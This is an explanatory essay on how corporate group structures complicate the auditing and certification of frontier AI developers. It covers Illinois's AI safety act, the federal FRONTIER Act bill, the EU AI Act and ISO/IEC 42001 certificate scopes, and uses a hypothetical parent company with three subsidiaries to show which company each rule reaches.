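# Auditing and certifying AI holding companies whose subsidiaries develop frontier models

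## What is an AI holding company, and what do audits and certificates attest?

An AI holding company controls other companies through ownership, and at least one of them develops or operates artificial intelligence systems. The holding company, or parent, may do little operating work itself. It holds shares, appoints directors and allocates money, while its subsidiaries employ the engineers, run the data centres and deal with customers. A parent and all the companies it controls form a group. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, belong to such groups.

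Customers and regulators can rarely check for themselves whether such a developer manages its risks, so they rely partly on audits and certificates. An audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation meets stated requirements, and it ends in a report. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that a defined object conforms to a standard. In a corporate group, establishing what that object is can take considerable work.

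### Separate companies under one controller

The law treats each company in a group as a separate person. A company can own property, employ people, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit in its own name, and it stays the same company when its shareholders or directors change. This principle, called separate legal personality, holds even when a single shareholder owns every share. A subsidiary's computers belong to the subsidiary, not to its parent, and a contract the subsidiary signs does not by itself bind the parent.

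Under limited liability, shareholders of a company that cannot pay its debts normally lose only what they invested, even if the shareholder is itself a company. So a subsidiary that causes a very large loss can go bankrupt without its victims being able to claim the parent's other assets. Courts make exceptions, and parents sometimes give up the protection by contract, for instance when they guarantee a subsidiary's loan.

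Lenders know this and can protect themselves by writing loan terms that also cover the borrower's subsidiaries. According to The Primer Desk (2026), an unsigned analysis of the rocket company SpaceX's filings, debts that came with the AI developer xAI put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line in February 2026, until the lenders waived the breach a month later. Someone harmed from a distance by an AI model has no contract in which to include such a term, which is one reason the boundaries between companies matter more for safety than for ordinary commerce.

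Ownership and control also need separating. Ownership is a claim on a company's value. Control is the power to decide what the company does, usually through the power to choose its board. The two tend to travel together, because ordinary shares carry votes, but they don't have to. A founder can hold shares with ten votes each, or a charter can let one shareholder appoint every director however small its stake. (Statutes define control, and the related term "affiliate", each in its own way.)

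Businesses sometimes split into separate companies to limit liability, so that the hazards of a new venture don't threaten the assets of an old one, but often they have more routine reasons. A country may require a local company before it grants a licence. Outside investors may want a share of one business but not the rest. A firm that buys a competitor may keep it as a separate company because its contracts and staff are already attached to it. Tax also plays a part. Few of these reasons have anything to do with AI safety, but each can put people, records or equipment in a different company from the people an auditor is talking to.

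### Three groups as of late 2026

Alphabet Inc. replaced Google as the group's listed parent company in a 2015 reorganisation, according to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, Alphabet describes itself as "a collection of businesses", the largest of which is Google, and reports Google in two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud. Alphabet has centralised frontier model development and reports it outside both segments, under "Alphabet-level activities". Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* says this category includes the development costs of its general AI models. The category lost $16.76 billion in 2025, while Google Services made an operating profit of $139.4 billion, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. The total does not show how much of the loss came from frontier models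 alone.

Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds Alphabet's Gemini models, but a named laboratory or a reporting segment is not necessarily a company. Segment accounts give investors an idea of what the research costs. They don't show which legal entity employs the researchers or holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy).

SpaceX became the parent of a frontier developer when it acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., xAI's holding company, effective 2 February 2026. xAI had itself acquired the owner of the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that both deals were between entities under common control. It also estimates that Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the stock market listing, most of them from a class of shares that carries ten votes each.

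xAI's current status as a company is harder to establish. Musk announced in May that it "will be dissolved as a separate company" (Bernama, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). In July the developer took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Yet in August Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) still referred to SpaceX's "xAI subsidiary". Neither an owner's announcement nor a new name on a website dissolves a company, so an auditor who needs to know which entity trains the Grok models would have to consult the company register and the employment contracts.

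One of the same group's data centres can also serve two competing developers, only one of which belongs to the group. In its original filing of May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at COLOSSUS II, a data centre in Memphis, and that it had agreed to sell computing capacity there and at the older COLOSSUS to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Under the agreements, Anthropic keeps ownership of its own models.

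OpenAI is the clearest case of control without majority ownership. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The share register alone does not identify the parent, because only the Foundation holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. A safety committee of the Foundation also oversees practice across both organisations, and under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the for-profit's directors must consider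 only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

Those percentages are a year old, and new share issues have probably changed them. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. A listing would change the percentages again. The Foundation's power to appoint the board does not depend on the size of its stake, so it could keep control of the company even as that stake shrinks.

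### Four kinds of checking

Audit, certification, accreditation and evaluation are different activities done by different people, though people writing about AI often use the words loosely and sometimes as synonyms.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | What the result states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An auditor independent of the work under examination | An organisation's practices and records, within an agreed boundary | Whether the organisation met stated requirements, and where it fell short |
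| Certification | A certification body, often a private firm | A defined object, such as a management system | That the object conforms to a named standard |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service | The certification body | That the certification body is competent and impartial for stated kinds of certification |
| Model evaluation | The developer, a contractor, a government institute or academics | A model, usually one version under chosen test conditions | What the model did in the tests |

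The most important standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work. According to a summary by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an organisation that follows the standard must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out inspections and issue certificates. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, governs how they work. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution.

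The accreditation body checks the certification body, the certification body audits the organisation, and the organisation manages its models. All of this can happen without anyone outside the organisation testing a model. A certificate is still useful evidence that an outsider has examined how the company handles AI risk and found a working process. Without it, a customer may have only the company's word. But as CEPA notes, a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude. It also does not establish compliance with the law. Separate European standards are meant to help establish compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

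A model evaluation provides direct evidence about a model, which no management-system audit does. For example, testers might find that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in every trial. That result does not show whether the company would have delayed the release if the trials had gone badly, or whether anyone outside the company has a copy of the weights. It may also be weak evidence about next month's version.

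Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use "audit" to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring. They divide audits by subject (governance, security and the model itself) and by step, since different parties may design an audit, collect the evidence and judge it. They studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need privileged access to the model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. Their evidence shows who does the auditing in those industries and under what conditions but, as they acknowledge, does not measure how well the auditing works. Their recommendation therefore assumes that a good match between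 auditor and conditions makes for a good audit.

The division by subject is useful for groups even if the reader prefers the narrower meaning of "audit". Governance questions concern whoever makes the decisions, security questions concern wherever the weights are stored, and model questions concern the model. These are all in roughly the same place in a company with one office, but they may be in different companies within a group.

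### Entity, system, model

It helps to keep apart three things that an audit or a certificate might be about.

A legal entity is a company with its own registration, accounts and directors. Legal duties attach to entities or people because only they can be fined or held liable in a lawsuit. A management system is a way of working, so it has no legal duties of its own. Its boundaries need not match a company's, and one system may cover four subsidiaries or a single department of one. A model is a technical artefact that one company can train, another can store, and a customer can run on its own machines.

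They also change at different speeds. A developer may replace its model several times during the life of one certificate while the legal entity stays the same. Or the entity may merge into its parent over a weekend while the same staff keep following the same procedures, so the system outlasts the company named in the paperwork.

Somebody who says "the company is certified" is therefore conflating at least two of these objects. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system. It names the company as the holder, so a reader can easily assume that everything the company owns has passed.

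### A hypothetical group

An invented group will serve to test the rules and proposals that follow. Its parent has no operations and owns three companies.

| Company | What it does | Revenue | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Owns the other three | None from operations | |
| Lab | Trains the models | $10 million a year | $1.2 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| Cloud | Stores the weights | $900 million a year | |
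| Products | Sells access to the models | $200 million a year | |

The group has 25 sites, and frontier training takes place at one of them. An outside contractor runs some of the evaluations.

This arrangement resembles an ordinary technology group, but what an audit or certificate covers would depend on which company is checked. The parent can change how everyone else behaves, yet an auditor who visited only the parent would find a board, its minutes and very little engineering. Dangerous capabilities would first appear at Lab, which has the smallest revenue of the three operating companies and may have no customers outside the group to ask it for a certificate. A thief would target Cloud. Products deals with customers, so it has the strongest commercial reason to obtain and display a certificate. A certificate for how Products sells access could be entirely accurate even if no auditor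 had visited the building where the training happens. The contractor, which is not part of the group, would produce results that describe models.

The same doubt arises in milder form with real corporate groups. CEPA lists Google Cloud among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but Alphabet reports its frontier model development outside the Google Cloud segment. The certificate may or may not cover that development, depending on its scope statement, which lists the activities, products, entities and sites included. The holder's name alone is therefore not enough to establish what a certificate covers. The parent company, the company that creates the risk and the company named on the certificate may all be different, so a law or an audit that applies to only one of them can miss the other two.

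## Which company in a group do frontier AI laws regulate?

American frontier AI laws regulate the company that trains a model or starts its training. Whether that company is large enough to have the heavier duties depends on its revenue combined with that of related companies, but those related companies mostly have no duties themselves. In the hypothetical group, the regulated company is therefore Lab. The European Union regulates the company that puts the model on the market, which could be Products.

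Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines the usual American definitions with a compulsory audit. The state's Senate passed it 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Daily Herald reported that legislators modelled it on bills in California and New York.

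### How Illinois defines a developer

Under the Illinois Act, a frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Person" covers individuals, companies, trusts, associations and a "group of persons acting in concert".

A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, whether directly or through other companies. Most of the expensive duties, including the audit, apply only to large frontier developers.

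Lab earns $10 million a year, so on its own it would be far below the line. Parent controls Lab, and Cloud and Products have the same controller as Lab, so all three are affiliates. Their revenue brings the total to $1.11 billion, and Lab becomes a large frontier developer. (Some of Lab's $10 million may be fees from Products, which group accounts would cancel out. The Act has no rule on this, but the total clears the threshold either way.)

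Affiliates matter only for this revenue total. Lab must write the safety framework, hire the auditor and pay any penalty. Cloud and Products supplied 99% of the revenue that triggered those duties, but they are not frontier developers because neither trains a model.

Parent could become a frontier developer in its own right if it initiates training. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "initiates." If Parent's board decided that the group needed a new model, set the budget and told Lab when to begin, a regulator would have a strong case that Parent initiated the training. Approval of Lab's annual budget would be weaker evidence, since most parents approve the budget of every subsidiary. If Parent did initiate the training, it would owe the same duties as Lab for the same model, because the Act counts its affiliates' revenue with its own. The Act has no rule for dividing the work between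 Parent and Lab. Presumably they could adopt one framework and hire one auditor, but each would be in breach if the framework or the audit were missing.

A state lawyer could also use the words "group of persons acting in concert" to reach Parent, by arguing that Parent, Lab and Cloud act in concert to train the model and so are together one "person" and one developer. This reading is bold, because the legislature would have had no reason to add up the revenue of affiliates if a corporate group already counted as one person. The phrase more likely covers researchers or firms who train a model together without forming a company. No court will have ruled on it yet, because the Act is not in force.

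The Act doesn't define control either. The OpenAI Foundation would almost certainly count as OpenAI Group's controller despite its minority stake, because it appoints the board. Microsoft, which has no such power, probably would not. The missing definition matters most for a small laboratory with a very rich minority investor, because the investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory.

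### What the Illinois auditor examines

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the main safety duties. Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It also requires reports on new models, regular summaries for the state government of the risks of internal use, and truthful public statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not cover the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because they are not in Section 10.

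The developer has to follow its framework, so the auditor has to examine conduct as well as documents. But the developer also writes the framework, and the Act lists the subjects it must cover without setting a minimum level of protection. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
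- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority
- the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

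The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, subject to security rules that the developer may impose, such as a ban on copying. Lab's framework must explain how Lab protects unreleased weights, but Cloud stores those weights, so the auditor can't check that part of the framework without evidence from Cloud. The Act doesn't require Cloud to provide it. Lab would need a contract with Cloud that gives the auditor a right of access, or an instruction from Parent to Cloud. If Cloud refused, Lab would be the company at risk of a penalty.

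The report's section on internal controls covers the developer's employees and contractors but does not mention affiliates. Cloud would be covered as a contractor if it stores the weights under a contract with Lab. Many groups have such contracts, often for tax reasons, but some share equipment and staff informally. An auditor also has no express duty to state which companies or sites the audit left out, though a careful reader may be able to work that out from the description of the methods.

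The independence rule has a similar limit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An audit firm that owned shares in Parent would have an indirect interest in Lab, so a sensible reading of the rule would exclude it. A firm that earns large consulting fees from Cloud is a harder case. Those fees give it a reason to please the group, but they aren't obviously a financial interest in Lab. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit, which might reveal the fees.

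### Duties that depend on another company

It is also unclear whether a frontier developer that sells through a sister company owes a transparency report. A frontier developer must publish this report by the time it deploys a new model, and deploying means making the model available to a third party. Lab hands its models to Products, which sells access to the public. If Products is a third party, Lab deploys the model at the handover and must publish its report by then. If companies in the same group are not third parties to one another, only Products deploys the model, and it owes no report because it isn't a frontier developer. The first reading fits the purpose of the Act and the ordinary rule that each company is a separate legal person, so Lab would be unwise to rely on the second.

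A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. Cloud's engineers would probably be the first to notice a theft of the weights, but the Act sets no deadline for them to tell Lab. In Illinois, a theft of weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has caused harm. The federal bill drops that condition, so Lab would have to report a theft from Cloud even if nobody had yet misused the stolen copy.

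The Act's whistleblower rules bind frontier developers, so they prohibit Lab from punishing an employee who manages safety risks and warns the authorities of a serious danger. Cloud isn't a frontier developer, so the rules don't prohibit it from dismissing a security engineer who does the same. The engineer may still be protected, because the Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan.

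### Owners and penalties in Illinois

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's name, offices, contacts and main owners. The developer must renew it every year and whenever ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially.

The threshold for naming an owner depends on whether the shares trade publicly. A privately held developer, or one with a privately held ultimate parent, must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must name only those who own at least 50%. A private subsidiary of a listed parent seems to fall under both rules. The legislature probably meant the 50% rule to apply to it, since otherwise that rule would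 rarely have any effect.

Based on the October 2025 figures, OpenAI would have to name both Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation while it remains private. If it listed its shares, neither would reach the 50% threshold, and the statement could omit the Foundation even though it still appointed the whole board. The statement also lists only owners, so in the hypothetical group it would name Parent but not Cloud or Products. The agency can close this gap without new legislation, because it may require further information on the form.

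The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one. Private individuals can't sue under the Act. The Act counts the group's revenue when classifying Lab as large, but not when setting penalties. A $1 million penalty equals a tenth of Lab's annual revenue but less than a thousandth of the group's.

The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is smaller, at $1,000 a day, but may apply to more companies because it covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without one. Cloud might count as operating Lab's models. But the Act doesn't define a large frontier model, and only large frontier developers have to file a statement, so Cloud would have a good defence.

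California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same $500 million revenue test and also counts affiliates. New York's RAISE Act, as amended before it takes effect in January 2027, follows it closely. Neither requires the annual independent audit that Illinois does. All three states therefore count revenue from companies that do not themselves owe the duties, and in Illinois the auditor has to work across that division. Two other California measures cover verification organisations (SB 813) and AI auditors (AB 1405).

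### The federal bill's two tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a national system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill defines a frontier developer much as Illinois does, as an entity that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training.

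The bill divides the larger developers into two tiers by revenue and AI spending, and a developer must meet both thresholds for its tier. A large frontier developer, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The calculation restarts on the first day of every month. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the most advanced level, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

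The table applies the thresholds to Lab. It assumes that revenues stayed level for three years and that only Lab spent money on AI development.

| Test | Threshold | Lab alone | Lab with affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: revenue, previous calendar year | Over $500 million | $10 million: no | $1.11 billion: yes |
| Federal lower tier: revenue, 36 months | Over $50 million | $30 million: no | $3.33 billion: yes |
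| Federal lower tier: AI spending, 36 months | At least $1 billion | $1.2 billion: yes | $1.2 billion: yes |
| Federal upper tier: revenue, 36 months | Over $5 billion | $30 million: no | $3.33 billion: no |
| Federal upper tier: AI spending, 36 months | At least $10 billion | $1.2 billion: no | $1.2 billion: no |

Counted together with its affiliates, Lab is a large frontier developer under both texts, though it falls well short of the federal upper tier. On its own, it would meet neither revenue threshold. It would miss even the low federal one because it earns so little, as research subsidiaries often do when a sister company deals with the customers.

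### Compliance and adequacy

The federal bill would require every large frontier developer to have an annual audit, starting no earlier than a year after enactment. Its wording closely follows the Illinois text, including the independence rule that names only the developer. But the federal auditor would check only compliance with the developer's own framework, while the Illinois auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10. The federal auditor would, however, have a right of access to people and systems as well as documents.

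Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, which neither audit does. The bill measures adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because knowing how a model might cause a disaster does little to help an assessor estimate its economic or medical value.

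| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large frontier developers | Large and very large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Question | Did the developer comply with Section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
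| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Right of access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, personnel and systems | Necessary materials, records, personnel and systems |
| Express duty to report limits on scope | No | No | Yes |

The duty in the last row would be valuable in a group because the IVO must describe any material limit on its scope, its access or the information it received. If Cloud refused to let an IVO inspect the servers that hold the weights, the IVO would have to say so in its report. The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, and the public would then receive a redacted version. The hypothetical group wouldn't benefit, because Lab isn't very large. Lab's compliance auditor could leave out Cloud and mention this only indirectly, in the account of methods.

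After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether they are enough. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a substantial change to the developer's operations. All these duties cover internal use as well as public release, so a very large developer couldn't avoid them by keeping a model inside the group.

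### The missing direct parent

The US House of Representatives bill doesn't mention direct control in its definition of an affiliate, a fault that affects holding companies. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is under the control or common control of another through that intermediary. In the Illinois Act, control can run "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

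Parent owns Lab's shares directly, with no company in between, so on a literal reading Parent is not Lab's affiliate. Whether Cloud and Products are affiliates is less clear. A government lawyer could argue that Parent is the intermediary that puts the three subsidiaries under common control. Lab's lawyer would answer that an intermediary is in the middle of a chain, and Parent is at the top. If Lab's lawyer won, Lab would have no affiliates. Its revenue over 36 months would be $30 million, and it would escape the audit despite spending $1.2 billion on AI.

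Longer ownership chains produce stranger results. If Parent owned Lab through a second holding company, Parent would be an affiliate, but the second holding company would not, even though it held Lab's shares directly.

This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. A test that adds up the revenue of affiliates has little point if it leaves out the developer's direct parent, and courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that defeats its purpose. The text shows other signs of haste, such as several clauses that refer to lettered subsections in the definitions, which are numbered. Congress could easily fix the problem by borrowing the Illinois wording. Until it does, a company near the threshold could argue in court that its direct parent's revenue doesn't count.

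### Emergency orders and the rest of the group

The federal bill would apply directly to affiliates in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

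An order against Lab would also bind Lab's affiliates and the successors of Lab and those affiliates. Cloud would have to stop running the model and Products would have to stop selling access to it, to the extent the order covered those activities. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. A director of Parent who told Lab to keep training would therefore risk prison, even though Parent has no engineers and no other duties under the bill.

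The faulty definition of an affiliate would matter less here, because an order also binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the developer in the prohibited activity. Parent could hardly claim ignorance if the Secretary sent it a copy. But the government would still have to prove that Parent knew of the order and took part, which it wouldn't need to do for an affiliate. That could cause delays in an emergency.

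Under the federal bill, a sister company counts towards the developer's size and has no routine safety duties of its own, but must obey an order when something goes badly wrong. Cloud's first contact with the regulator might be an order to shut down a model, and an earlier audit of Lab might have given Cloud no reason to prepare for one.

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It counts an entity that owns a model as a developer, but the bill's own safety duties apply only to an entity that trained the model or initiated the training. If the group transferred ownership of its models to Parent, and Parent took no part in training, the July text would stop Illinois from requiring Parent to have an audit and would not require one itself.

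### Where the federal bill stood in December 2026

The House hadn't passed the bill by 9 September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted a committee to consider amendments that month, with new language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

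On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The revision would replace the limit on state laws with a federal floor, so states could keep more protective rules. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased. Therefore, no corrected definition of an affiliate was public.

A floor would leave room for the Illinois audit, but somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also raised this question. Illinois auditors check more duties, while federal auditors would have better access, so a court or an official might have to compare the two laws clause by clause. To handle some of the overlap, the Illinois agency can designate federal rules that are at least equivalent,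 including on outside audits, and a developer that follows them then counts as complying with the state Act.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the new majorities would press for frontier model safety legislation, but considered its scope and timing uncertain because a Republican remains president. The July text is best read as evidence of what its sponsors wanted, and a company shouldn't plan its audits around the exact thresholds.

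### The European provider

The EU AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model. A provider is a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that has another company develop a model for it and then markets the model itself is the provider.

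In the hypothetical group, Products would be the provider if it commissioned the model from Lab and sold access under its own brand. If Lab developed the model on its own initiative and supplied it to Products under Lab's name, Lab would more likely be the provider. An outsider might see no difference between the two arrangements. Which company is the provider would depend on contracts within the group, who owns the brand, and which company first supplied the model to the European market.

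Lab could therefore be responsible for a model in Illinois while Products is responsible for the same model in Europe. Products would have to use Lab's records to document training it didn't carry out. A group can manage this if the companies cooperate, but an auditor who has examined Lab for Illinois shouldn't assume that the work also covers Products as the European provider.

The EU AI Act reserves its most serious obligations for models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Lab's low revenue would not affect whether its model is covered, and nobody would need to identify Lab's affiliates to find out.

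Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model alongside the provider's own staff. A provider doesn't need them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Like other model evaluations, these tests don't cover how a group divides work among its companies.

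### Should the law regulate entities or models?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that regulation be triggered mainly by a characteristic of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, rather than by the computing power used to train a particular model. Training compute is an unreliable guide to capability, partly because developers can improve a model's performance with computing done after training. Many risks also arise from how a company behaves across all its models, including how it guards its research, what it does with models before release, and whether its managers listen to warnings. A spending trigger would spare small companies that couldn't afford the paperwork.

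This argument is strong when applied to a corporate group. Cloud might store ten models behind one set of security controls, and examining those controls ten times just because the law treats each model separately would make little sense. A rule about the organisation also still applies when Lab replaces a model.

American legislators have adopted part of the idea. They still identify frontier developers by training compute, but then use the finances of each developer and its affiliates to decide which developers have heavier duties.

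Revenue is a weaker measure than spending. An independent laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $40 million would fall outside the Illinois audit and both federal tiers, while a rival with an identical model and a profitable parent would be covered. Revenue does show whether a company can afford an audit, but so does spending $2 billion. The federal spending test is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan intended, and it would cover this laboratory if the bill didn't also require a minimum revenue.

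A trigger based on company size may also miss small developers as training costs fall. If a dangerous model eventually costs $100 million to train, a company could build one without approaching the federal spending threshold. The July bill would make this harder to correct because it lets officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. That restriction protects small firms from a gradual expansion of the rules, but it relies on dangerous models remaining expensive to train.

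Corporate groups present a more basic difficulty, since "the entity" could mean Lab, Parent or all four companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons for looking at the organisation apply to the company that guards the weights and the company that decides when to release a model, which may be different companies in a group. Illinois and the federal sponsors took account of this when measuring size, but assigned the routine work to the developer alone. A legislature could keep this arrangement but make it easier to audit by requiring any affiliate that stores a model's weights or controls its release to give the developer's auditor access.

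## What does a certificate for an AI management system cover?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation governs its AI work, within a scope that the organisation sets itself. Certification is voluntary. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, three years before the first compulsory audits in Illinois can begin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say publicly which products or activities their certified systems cover, but they say much less about model training, research and the internal use of unreleased models.

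### Drawing the boundary

Clause 4.3 of the standard requires an organisation to define and document the scope of its AI management system. The organisation must consider the internal and external issues that affect its AI work, and what interested parties such as customers and regulators require of it. The clause sets no minimum size, so the scope can be a whole company, one department or a single product.

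In *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, the certification body Sensiba advises organisations to identify their roles first, then choose which AI systems, teams, activities and locations to include. In the standard's terms, a producer develops AI systems, a provider supplies them to others, and a user works with them. One company can have all three roles. The systems it chooses may include some still in development.

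In the hypothetical group, Products could call itself a provider and limit its management system to its sales platform. Lab could call itself a producer and include model design, training and evaluation in its system. Parent could instead set up one system for all three subsidiaries, but it would have to show an auditor that Lab, Cloud and Products follow the same policies in practice.

Sensiba's two sample scope statements resemble what Products might write. Both describe a provider that deploys, monitors and improves AI models behind a named product. Only one mentions a location, a headquarters in California with remote staff around the world, and neither mentions training a new model or using one internally. That may be adequate for an ordinary software firm, but a frontier developer that copied either sample would leave out the work in which a dangerous capability is most likely to appear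 first.

### Choosing the controls

The organisation next assesses its AI risks and chooses controls, the measures it will use to manage them. Annex A of the standard provides a reference list of controls. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*, a guide from the data company Snowflake, lists their subjects as AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessments, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relationships with third parties.

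An organisation need not apply every control on the list. It records which ones it applies, which it leaves out and why, in a document called the statement of applicability. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, so two companies with the same certificate may apply quite different ones.

Certification can leave gaps in a group even when each company has a good reason for what it excludes. Products buys finished models from Lab, so it could reasonably exclude controls on collecting training data. If Lab has no certified system, no certification auditor will examine the training data. Products would still need to manage Lab as a supplier, and its auditor could ask to see how it does so. But the auditor would be examining what Products knows about Lab, which may be no more than Lab chose to tell it.

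A scope statement can cite the statement of applicability by version and date, as one of Sensiba's samples does. A customer can then ask for that version and see what the company left out. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an "ISO SoA" (the usual abbreviation for a statement of applicability), but the surrounding text concerns information security and privacy certificates rather than ISO/IEC 42001.

### The audit and the years after it

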